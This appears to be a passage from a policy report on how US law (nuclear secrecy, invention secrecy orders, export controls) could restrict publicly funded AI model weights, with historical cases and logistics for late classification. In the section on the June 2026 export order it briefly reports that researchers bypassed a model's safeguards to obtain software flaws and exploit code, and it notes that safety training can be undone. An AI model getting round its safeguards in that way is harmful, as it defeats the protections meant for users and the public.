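An agency that can't classify the weights under the executive order may look for another law that restricts them. Under NSDD-189's exception for statutes, that law must already authorize the restriction, and the agency must meet the law's conditions. The agency will usually need another department's help, because the Energy Department administers nuclear secrecy, the Patent and Trademark Office issues secrecy orders on inventions, and the Commerce Department runs the main export controls. The Congressional Research Service (2003) grouped all three as controls on privately generated scientific information, so they can apply to weights the government doesn't own or control.

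Export control is the only serious possibility for the model in the example. The Atomic Energy Act is the most powerful of these laws, but it matters mainly for models that deal with nuclear science.

### Information that is secret from the start

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls in peacetime, according to *Security Classification of Information*.

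The definition of Restricted Data has no condition about ownership. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), if a private citizen thought up a weapon design and scribbled it on a napkin, the government could in theory claim the napkin. Even if an agency decided before the award that a project needed no classification, any Restricted Data in the results is still classified, because the secrecy comes from the statute.

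The popular phrase "born secret" describes the statute better than the Department of Energy's procedure, in which somebody still has to recognise the information. Under the department's rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), trained reviewers check documents against guides to what is already secret. For new information, the director of the department's Office of Classification makes the first determination. To be classified, the information must concern one of the three subjects, and its release must be reasonably likely to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director then considers whether experts already know it, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The director can't classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

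### When weights might contain Restricted Data

The simplest case is a model trained on secret documents. Language models can memorise passages from their training text, so the weights of a model trained on secret weapons reports may well contain parts of those reports.

A harder case is a model trained only on open physics that produces secret information. The 2018 rule presumes that basic science, including physics and materials science, is unclassified. However, it presumes that the properties of materials under conditions reached in nuclear explosions are classified if those properties are useful mainly for weapons. A team could train a materials model on ordinary laboratory measurements and find that it also predicts well how materials behave under those extreme conditions.

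Whether the weights would then be "data concerning" nuclear weapons is debatable, because the answer doesn't exist until somebody runs the model. An official could reply that a compressed file is also unreadable until somebody opens it. That comparison works well if the model has memorised a document, but less well if it derives the answer from public physics. A good graduate student might derive the same answer, and the student would not be treated as Restricted Data.

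The university may be unable to settle the question on its own. Only someone cleared to see the secret figures can confirm that the model's answers match them, and that person can't report the match to an uncleared team. Under the 2018 rule, the classification office answers questions from anyone, so a university planning a nuclear model should ask it for current guidance on AI before training starts. The university should also check the latest text of the rule, since eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* recorded changes in July 2026.

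Most open scientific models are at little risk. The department presumes that basic science, magnetic confinement fusion and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. Uranium enrichment is the main civilian exception. The model in the example finds flaws in software, which is unrelated to the three subjects. If it found a way to sabotage the software that protects American nuclear weapons, the description of that flaw would probably be Restricted Data, but this would be a weak reason to treat the weights as nuclear secrets.

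### The SILEX decision

Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing a method of enriching uranium with lasers in 1992. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. In June 2001, the US energy secretary classified parts of the process as Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), doesn't identify those parts.

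The department published it because of a safeguard it had adopted in 1998, after public interest groups criticised the idea of classifying private information. Only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register, though the announcement need not give details. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90* has the same rule.

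Secrecy News reported that the government had not used this power for more than twenty years. It later published a correction adding two other cases that officials who had run the classification office recalled. One involved another laser method of separating isotopes, and the other involved laser fusion technology that the private company KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s. The government has rarely used the power, and every known use concerns technology closely related to bombs or bomb materials.

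The government classified SILEX under the Atomic Energy Act even though the technology was privately owned and had been in development for years, so a university could not rely on either fact to prevent classification under that Act. The universities' argument that the government doesn't own or control their weights could defeat classification under the executive order, but under the Act it would only move the decision up to the secretary or deputy secretary and require a public notice.

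However, the case is a poor guide to how a dispute over an open model would go. An Energy Department official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the result. They could continue their work in secret. The two countries had signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 to allow deployment in the United States, and Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* describes continuing plans for a plant in Kentucky. A company that sells enrichment has little reason to publish its methods. Secrecy would defeat the whole purpose of an open programme, and its members would be much more likely to sue. A court might then have to decide how far the Act can limit private speech.

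The government might still be able to restrict weights that have already been published. Under the 2018 rule, an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify Restricted Data, and people with access to such data are not allowed to confirm whether a published claim is accurate. But the director can't classify new information in an area the government has already declassified if that information has spread widely in the open literature.

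### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. The government gave the computer scientist George Davida such an order in 1978. These orders can cover only inventions described in a patent application.

Model weights are an unlikely subject for a patent, and a team that plans to give them away has little reason to seek one. But if one of the universities applied for a patent on a new training method and received a secrecy order, it would have to stop disclosing the method and perhaps withhold weights or code that revealed it. A university can avoid this by publishing the method without applying for a patent.

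### Export controls and unreleased weights

Export law also controls private information for national security reasons, although Secrecy News called these two acts the only such controls. Export law covers both technology sent abroad and "deemed exports", which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Deemed export rules could affect half the members of a university AI team.

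The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations exclude published technology and software. Weights that anyone may download and pass on should qualify for this exclusion. Unreleased weights don't, and weights permanently restricted to vetted researchers probably don't either, because the researchers can't share them further. Releasing weights only to vetted researchers therefore gives a university less protection under export law than putting them on a public website.

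The regulations also exclude technology and software that result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. This exclusion can cover unreleased weights. In month 18 of the example, the checkpoint is a research result that the universities have promised to publish, so a foreign doctoral student can probably work with it without a licence.

The universities could lose this protection if they accept the agency's request to withhold the weights for security reasons, and the student might then need a licence. The universities should get Commerce's view in writing before agreeing to any pause.

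Weights that lose the exclusion don't automatically need a licence, because the regulations require licences only for particular items, destinations and users. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Weights have had no entry of their own since. Until June 2026 a developer could reasonably have concluded that export law had little effect on most models.

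### The order that took two models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

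The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and produce working code to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that the weaker models it tested could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has a product to defend, but the government has published no competing account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

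On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos, but only for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter. He lifted the rest on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. The company restored access on 1 July.

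The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, in the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had first gone through the Act's interagency and public notice process (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)).

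The biggest weakness was the claim that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Commerce had said otherwise in three advisory opinions on cloud software between 2009 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the case.

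This weakness does not help the universities in the example, because they want to hand over the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's prompts releases any technology, but concludes that giving access to the weights probably does. The universities would therefore have to rely on the exclusions. The provision on military intelligence applies only to items "subject to" the export regulations, and excluded research results are not. It is much less clear whether Commerce could use the 2018 Act to control weights that its own regulations exclude.

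Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that controls on the developer lose most of their effect once the weights are public. Massey makes a similar point about limits on foreign investment in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025). Those limits work by blocking transactions, and downloading a free model doesn't require one.

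### The unpublished review framework

The order on advanced AI that Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's letter was less restrictive. Its review of new models is voluntary and is not a licensing system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House finalized the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

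Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that three people familiar with the policy had told POLITICO it would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described a narrower exemption, covering open-weight models made by US companies. The difference could matter for a university consortium, which is not a company. Open-source developers were poorly placed to clarify this because the White House had largely left them out of its preview of the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the models it covers as an unknown.

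Even a broad exemption would not protect the universities from classification or export control, because it only excuses them from a voluntary review. It may also make a late intervention more likely, because an exempt university might first learn of the government's concerns from a letter like Lutnick's, while a company that submits its model can learn of them before release. The exemption is also odd on security grounds, since Anthropic could switch off its models within hours, but nobody can switch off weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It makes more sense if open models are well behind the best closed ones, as they were when POLITICO reported the exemption.

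### Whether the exception makes the promise hollow

Critics of NSDD-189 warned in 1986 that an agency unable to classify a result could restrict it under another law. The June order makes their warning more credible than it has been for decades. Commerce acted within three days of a model's release, on disputed evidence, and the company complied immediately although it disagreed. The funding agency in the example could ask Commerce to send the universities a similar letter, and most university lawyers would advise obeying it. The exclusion for fundamental research is not a permanent barrier, because it is in Commerce's own regulations and the department could narrow it without changing the directive.

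The reply is that the statutes leave an open programme better protected than a private company. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, and a team can avoid a secrecy order by not seeking a patent. The export exclusions protect people who intend to publish, so they were of little use to Anthropic, which kept its weights private. A licence requirement also probably could not stop the universities from releasing the weights to everyone, because publication takes most technology outside the export regulations, though few lawyers would want to rely on that.

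The reply is stronger under current law. The directive still offers meaningful protection to a team that intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions, but that protection depends on Commerce keeping the exclusion and respecting it. A programme that releases its weights only to vetted researchers has much less protection.

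## What happened when governments stepped in after research had begun

Since the 1970s, American officials have tried several times to restrict publicly funded research that was already under way or finished. Outside nuclear technology, none of the best-known attempts ended in classification. Officials used patent law, export rules, the terms of a grant or a request, and most of the restrictions lasted less than a year.

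### George Davida's cipher device

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, an associate professor there. Six months later the Patent and Trademark Office ordered him to keep the device secret. If he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson panel's report. The office gave no reason or end date for the order, and did not tell Davida whether he could appeal.

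The NSF had apparently paid for some of the work. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) identifies the likely patent, which states that the government has rights in the invention under an NSF grant. But the grant seems unrelated to the order. Three engineers in Seattle who planned to market a cheap voice scrambler also received an order.

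Defense agencies decide which inventions to keep secret, and the patent office issues the secrecy orders. An assistant commissioner of the patent office called its role "basically ministerial" at a 1980 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981).

The patent office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, about two months after issuing it. The university's side had not used the formal procedure for challenging it. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, credited steps that the university's administration had apparently taken behind the scenes. Bremer had dealt with the application, so his account is good evidence, though secondhand. Publicity probably helped too, since Wallerstein describes a furor over the orders. The Seattle engineers' order was not withdrawn until October.

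### The NSA and Leonard Adleman's grant

In 1977 a programme officer at the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to let the National Security Agency (NSA) comment on cryptography proposals, but warned that the foundation would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest both had research proposals before the NSF. They were two of the three inventors of RSA, an encryption method that became widely used in internet security.

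Admiral Inman, then the NSA's director, wrote to the NSF about the two proposals in July and August 1980. The NSA thought that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men apply to the NSA for funding instead. If they had accepted, their sponsor would have had the power to classify their results and, depending on the terms, a good claim to control them.

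The NSF funded Adleman anyway on 9 December, four or five months after the NSA's letter. Since it had not yet made the award, it could have refused him the money without classifying anything. Instead it wrote into the grant a procedure for classifying his results later. Adleman had to report any result that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to 60 days while the NSF reviewed it. If the results were classified, he had to help secure his notes and papers.

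Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording. It argued that the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The dispute delayed Rivest much longer than the clause had delayed Adleman. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest got his grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after the NSA wrote to the foundation.

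Cryptographers and the NSA meanwhile tried voluntary review. The NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to journals. An author who disagreed with the NSA's comments could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the result. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers. It found security problems in two and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

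Davida sat on the group that designed the scheme and was the only member to oppose it. He feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. The NSA had the opposite worry, that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Cryptography was also a far smaller field than AI research is now. Wallerstein pointed out that it was unusually easy to review, with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency that understood them.

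### The San Diego conference

Officials disrupted the 1982 meeting of optical engineers in San Diego in less than a day. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that some talks might break export rules. The next morning Defense Department officials called authors to a hotel room. *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (Goodwin, 1983) reports that the officials asked whether the department had sponsored the work and whether the authors had clearance for their papers. One engineer recalled that nobody had asked for a withdrawal, but that the thought of the penalties was frightening enough.

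The authors had done the work under Defense Department contracts, and none of it was classified. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had two papers on the programme. He told Ackland and Atlas that everything in them came from the open literature or his team's own experiment (*U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, 1982). His university required its researchers to share all their results openly.

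The Pentagon said it acted because four Soviet scientists were attending. It blamed the late timing partly on contractors who had submitted their papers only two or three weeks beforehand. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, claimed that the department had averted "a significant security disaster". Since many of the papers were later cleared, his claim can hardly have been true of all of them. Reagan's science adviser called the episode "unfortunate and ill-timed".

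The effect spread to other meetings. An Army scientist was due to speak at a conference in New Orleans in February 1983 about the use of optical fibres in missiles. The Army labelled the subject sensitive, and the scientist withdrew, followed by the other speakers in the session. Goodwin reported that Hughes Aircraft displayed its own fibre-guided system in the exhibit hall throughout the meeting and that nobody complained.

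### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections by February 2013. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam.

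NIH had paid for research on this question but did not know that the results could be dangerous until the teams submitted their manuscripts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The agency in the weights example has a better excuse, because nobody had set out to build a model that finds software flaws. It is more like the funders of a 2001 mousepox study, in which researchers looking for a way to control pests unexpectedly made the virus resistant to vaccination. The result raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox.

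The government sent the flu manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that members began receiving them on 12 October 2011. The board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, passed this nonbinding advice on to *Nature* and *Science* but had no power over either journal.

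The editors would consider cuts only if flu researchers who needed the full results could still get them, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The department tried to devise a system for this but gave up. Someone would have had to store the details, decide which scientists qualified, stop them from passing the information on, and make all this work across borders. A World Health Organization panel favoured full publication, partly because countries that supplied virus samples might stop if they could not see the results.

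At the end of March 2012 the board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, whose hybrid virus had not killed any ferrets, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The members had received new data on the disease and a secret security briefing. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, roughly seven and eight months after the board received the manuscripts.

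### Why nobody classified them

The Congressional Research Service treated NSDD-189 as the policy in force during the dispute. Under the directive, the department could request cuts because the scientists and journals were free to refuse, but compelling them would have required classification.

The government doesn't appear to have explained why it didn't classify the papers. Their subject was probably eligible, since a recipe for a more contagious virus could fall under the classification order's category for weapons of mass destruction. But classification would have hidden the results from most of the people tracking the virus, including health officials in countries where it was spreading. And Fouchier had already announced his main finding at a conference in Malta in September 2011, a month before the board saw his manuscript.

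The order's condition on government ownership or control would have raised another problem. Fouchier's results came from a Dutch team in a Dutch hospital, and American control over them would have depended on the terms of NIH's funding. Kawaoka's paper would have been easier for the US government to bring under the order, but it was the less alarming of the two.

Soon afterwards, in March 2012, the White House issued a policy that allowed for classifying research already under way. Agencies had to review all the life science research they funded for dangerous experiments on certain pathogens and toxins. If such a project had already begun, the agency should try to add safeguards by changing the award or getting the researchers to agree. If safeguards weren't enough, it was to consider asking the researchers to cut material from their publications, classifying the research, or ending the funding.

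Within about a month, NIH checked 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and found 10 that raised concern, seven of them on influenza. NSDD-189 requires this kind of periodic review, and it was manageable because the policy named the pathogens and types of experiment.

Later officials have preferred to cut off funding. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, NIH suspended funding for dangerous research of this kind in June 2025 in response to a presidential order issued in May. Suspending an award can halt the work, but it doesn't make existing results secret.

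### The Dutch export licence

While the US government was asking for cuts, the Dutch government told parliament in March 2012 that Fouchier needed an export licence to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. The EU regulation it relied on, meant to prevent the spread of weapons, exempts basic research. Fouchier said his study was basic research that also had practical benefits, and vowed never to apply for a licence. A Dutch official replied that the exemption did not cover the study, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

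Fouchier could have gone to prison for up to six years. In late April, less than two months after the government's announcement, he applied for the licence under protest and got it. It was never clear whether he would have needed one to publish in a European journal, and the European Society for Virology complained about this (ESV, 2015).

Erasmus then challenged the requirement, and in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The court held that judges should read the regulation's exceptions strictly and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

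The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in July 2015 on procedural grounds. Erasmus had applied for and received the licence, so it had nothing left to win and the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could require a licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) quotes Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, who thought the practical lesson was to sue before applying for a licence, though doing so could delay publication.

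Dutch ministers accepted part of the criticism. In a letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis* (bird flu crisis), the Dutch government (2012) admitted it had no policy for research with both civilian and harmful uses when scientists applied for money, did the work or published. The Dutch academy of sciences later proposed a permanent commission that researchers could consult at any point in a project. The government turned this down in 2014, preferring its own export control and biosecurity offices.

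### The 2026 request to AI companies

In December 2026 there was another dispute over cryptography, this time about research inside private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies stopped. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

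On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. By then the NSA had publicly urged organisations to upgrade and issued instructions for doing so.

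The companies paid for this research themselves, so NSDD-189 did not apply to it. An official could make the same request of a university with a federal award, and the university could refuse.

The companies could also keep a secret more easily than a university could. VandeHei reports that their talks with the government began in the summer and stayed secret for months. If three universities were training a model in public, with students and foreign staff on the team, and stopped releasing checkpoints, somebody would almost certainly ask why.

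### How the cases compare

| Case | Funder | Stage of the work | Tool | Who objected | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davida's device, 1978 | NSF, at least in part | Six months after the patent application | Secrecy order | The university | Patent office withdrew the order | About two months |
| Adleman and Rivest, 1980 | NSF | Proposal | NSA objection, then a review clause in the grant | MIT | NSF funded both and changed the clause for MIT | Four to five months for Adleman; over a year for Rivest |
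| San Diego papers, 1982 | Defense Department | Finished papers, hours before the meeting | Export rules and the department's clearance process | Authors and universities | Authors withdrew over 150 papers; many later got clearance | Less than a day to disrupt the meeting |
| Bird flu papers in the US, 2011–12 | NIH | Finished manuscripts | Request for cuts | Many scientists and a WHO panel | Journals published revised papers | Seven to eight months |
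| Fouchier's paper in the Netherlands, 2012 | NIH | Finished manuscript | Export licence | Fouchier and Erasmus | Government granted the licence; courts left the main question open | Under two months for the licence; until 2015 in court |
| AI and cryptography, 2026 | The companies | Research under way | Reported request to pause, which the NSA disputes | No company in public | Unclear who paused; two companies announced weaknesses | Summer to December |

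Only the bird flu papers tested NSDD-189. The disputes of 1978, 1980 and 1982 came before Reagan signed it, and the 2026 research was private. Universities and officials therefore can't use the older cases to prove whether the directive protects results.

Governments mostly acted when someone was about to disclose a result in a patent application, talk or manuscript. Funders often learn only then what they have paid for. That is a bad time to intervene, because the researchers have already done the work and may have told colleagues about it. The exception is the grant to Adleman, whose terms the NSF could settle calmly because he had not yet produced anything.

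Threats worked quickly even when their legal basis was doubtful. Researchers in San Diego withdrew their papers overnight, and Fouchier gave in within weeks of promising that he never would. Researchers had more success through negotiation and publicity than in court. Erasmus spent years on a lawsuit that settled nothing, while Davida's university got its order withdrawn without suing.

This record probably makes late intervention look less effective than it is, because people hear about a case when somebody objects, and those who object are more likely to get a restriction lifted. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the patent office issued 243 secrecy orders in fiscal year 1979, 200 of them on applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived. Most of the 43 orders on unmarked applications never became widely known. Cases in which a researcher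 quietly agreed to drop a paper would be even harder to find.

It is also impossible to tell from six disputes how often intervention prevents harm. No one can say what Soviet engineers would have learned in San Diego, or whether a delay of several months kept the flu research methods from a terrorist. And the tools governments used and the risks they addressed differed too much for an average to be meaningful.

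### How weights differ from a paper

All the disputes over publicly funded work concerned ideas that fit in a document. The example model's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each, as is common. A paper is tens of thousands of times smaller, and a scientist can reveal its main point in a sentence, as Fouchier did in Malta.

Unreleased weights are easier to contain than an unpublished finding because the file is so large. Nobody can memorise it or reveal it in a conference talk, and the universities can check which machines hold copies and who has downloaded one. This advantage disappears on release, when anyone with a fast home internet connection could download the whole file in under an hour. The training recipe is also harder to contain than the weights, because team members would remember it and take it to their next jobs.

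One of the tests NSABB proposed for restricting flu research was whether misuse would require "little or no additional information" and only readily accessible skills and materials. The flu papers did not clearly meet that test, because a reader would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus. The weights come much closer, because anyone who rents a few powerful chips can run them within hours. Breaking into a well-defended system might still take some expertise, however.

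Redaction, which the board first recommended for the flu papers, doesn't work for weights. An editor can delete a list of mutations and leave a readable paper. But a model's ability to find software flaws is spread across a huge number of parameters and overlaps with its general ability to program, so nobody can simply cut it out. Developers can train a model to perform worse at a particular task, but others can often undo this, just as they can undo safety training.

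But access to a model is easier to control than access to a paper. The health department couldn't find a way to share the flu details with some scientists without the details spreading, because anyone who has read a list of mutations can repeat it. A university can run a model on its own computers, let approved researchers query it without giving them the weights, and cut off anyone who misuses it. This arrangement would greatly limit researchers who want to examine the model's internal workings or train it further.

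Delay may also be more useful for a model like this one. NSABB thought it could make sense to hold back a finding until countermeasures were ready, which for a new flu strain could mean waiting for a vaccine. Software companies can often fix a known flaw in days or weeks. If the universities agreed to postpone the release by two months and let those companies use the model in the meantime, the companies could fix many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find first.

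## Carrying out a late classification, and contesting one

If an official decides that the weights in the example meet the classification order's conditions, the people who trained the model are no longer entitled to see them, even though the files are still on university computers. The agency has to stop the release, find all the copies and move them to approved machines. It also has to assemble a cleared team and decide what happens to the award, and the universities have to decide whether to help.

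### Stopping the release and finding the copies

The agency should notify all three universities on the day of the decision. Under the Obama administration's order, a classified document must show its level, who classified it, the reason, and the date or event that will end the classification. A file of 70 billion numbers has no cover page for these markings, so the notice should identify each file by a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. Release can stop within hours if someone also stops the automatic jobs that copy new checkpoints to partners, and any download of a checkpoint after the notice means this step is failing.

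The notice has limited force. Grantees who knowingly or negligently disclose properly classified information face sanctions under the order, but the sanctions it lists, such as a reprimand or loss of access to secrets, mean little to a university that never had access. Prosecution under the Espionage Act is possible, but Mark and Scher note that officials often deal with leaks outside the courts because a trial could reveal more secrets. Suspending payments would probably get a university's attention sooner.

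The agency then needs a list of every copy. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's security manual for contractors, also covers grantees that handle classified information. Under the July 2026 text on eCFR, an organisation that learns of a possible loss must begin an inquiry immediately and, if it confirms the loss, report promptly to the government. The universities have no clearance, but the agency would probably ask them to do the same, checking storage logs, backups, cloud accounts and laptops. The search should take about a week for three well-run clusters. If new copies are still turning up in the third week, the list will probably never be complete.

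### Moving the weights

Finding a secure site that may hold the files can take months, even though copying them there takes only hours. Under the manual, neither an organisation nor its staff may have access to classified information until the government finds the organisation eligible, a decision usually called a facility clearance. A university can't apply for one itself, so a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Its senior manager, security officer and insider threat official all need personal clearances. Approval to store classified information is a separate decision. A joint venture that exists only by contract can't hold a facility clearance, so each of the three universities would probably need its own.

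Clearing those officials could take more than six months at a university with no existing clearances, although the government may grant interim eligibility. Moving the weights to a national laboratory that already has approval and has chips to spare would be quicker.

This step is failing if classified files appear on ordinary computers, which is called a data spill. Spills happen even at experienced organisations. According to k4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, an anonymous analysis of government data, they made up 58.9% of the 815 violations recorded at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. A team used to sharing everything would probably do worse at first.

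### Clearing the staff

Each person who works on the weights must hold a clearance, need the information, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A university may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only as many as the work requires. A doctoral student on an outside fellowship might not count as an employee.

New industry applicants wait an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. More than half of that time passes after the investigation ends, while officials decide whether to grant the clearance. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 156 and 227 days for the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, but those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so comparing the two sets exaggerates the slowdown. The number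 of pending investigations did grow, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*.

The council also reports that about 80% of the workers it has data on start their jobs before the final decision. That is little help here, because being allowed to start a job doesn't give them access to classified information. The agency should worry if the people who know how to run the training start resigning before their clearances arrive.

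Waiting for a clearance won't help most foreign researchers, because ordinarily only US citizens can get one. Permanent residents are excluded too, although export law treats them like citizens. Agencies can give a foreign employee a "limited access authorization", but they rarely do. The universities could move these researchers to unclassified work. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses their job usually has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on the model may have to start again.

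A university that refuses classified work can leave the project, since nobody can make it seek a clearance. Its copies of the weights are harder to deal with, because a contractor that loses its eligibility must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed, but an uncleared university never agreed to such terms. Most universities would probably hand over the files if the agency covered their costs. A university that thinks the government never controlled the weights could keep them, and the agency would then have to go to court.

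### Settling the award

The agency generally can't write new secrecy terms into a cooperative agreement without the recipient's consent. Under the 2024 version of the government-wide grant rules, the agency can end an award if the recipient agrees or breaks the terms, or if the terms otherwise allow it. The universities can recover costs they properly incurred before termination, and the cost of some commitments they couldn't cancel, such as rented computing time. They have 120 days to submit final reports, though disputes over money can last far longer. This step is failing if the universities are still paying idle staff and nobody has agreed in writing who bears the cost.

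### The example in numbers

Forty checkpoints of 140 gigabytes each take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. If each of the three clusters holds a full set, there are 120 files to account for, totaling 16.8 terabytes before backups. Checkpoints that also contain the data needed to resume training would be several times larger.

The agency might not need to classify all 40 checkpoints. If only the last ten can find software flaws well, it could classify those ten, which total 1.4 terabytes, and leave the rest open. But if the team saved checkpoints at even intervals, anyone with the thirtieth checkpoint, the training data and the published recipe would need only about a quarter of the original computing to finish the training.

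The project has 120 staff, of whom 45 are not US citizens. Assume that none of the 120 has a clearance and none of the 45 gets limited access. Assume also that one in five of the 75 citizens declines, leaves or fails to get a clearance. That leaves 60 people, half the team. If the universities have equal shares of staff and one refuses classified work, 40 remain.

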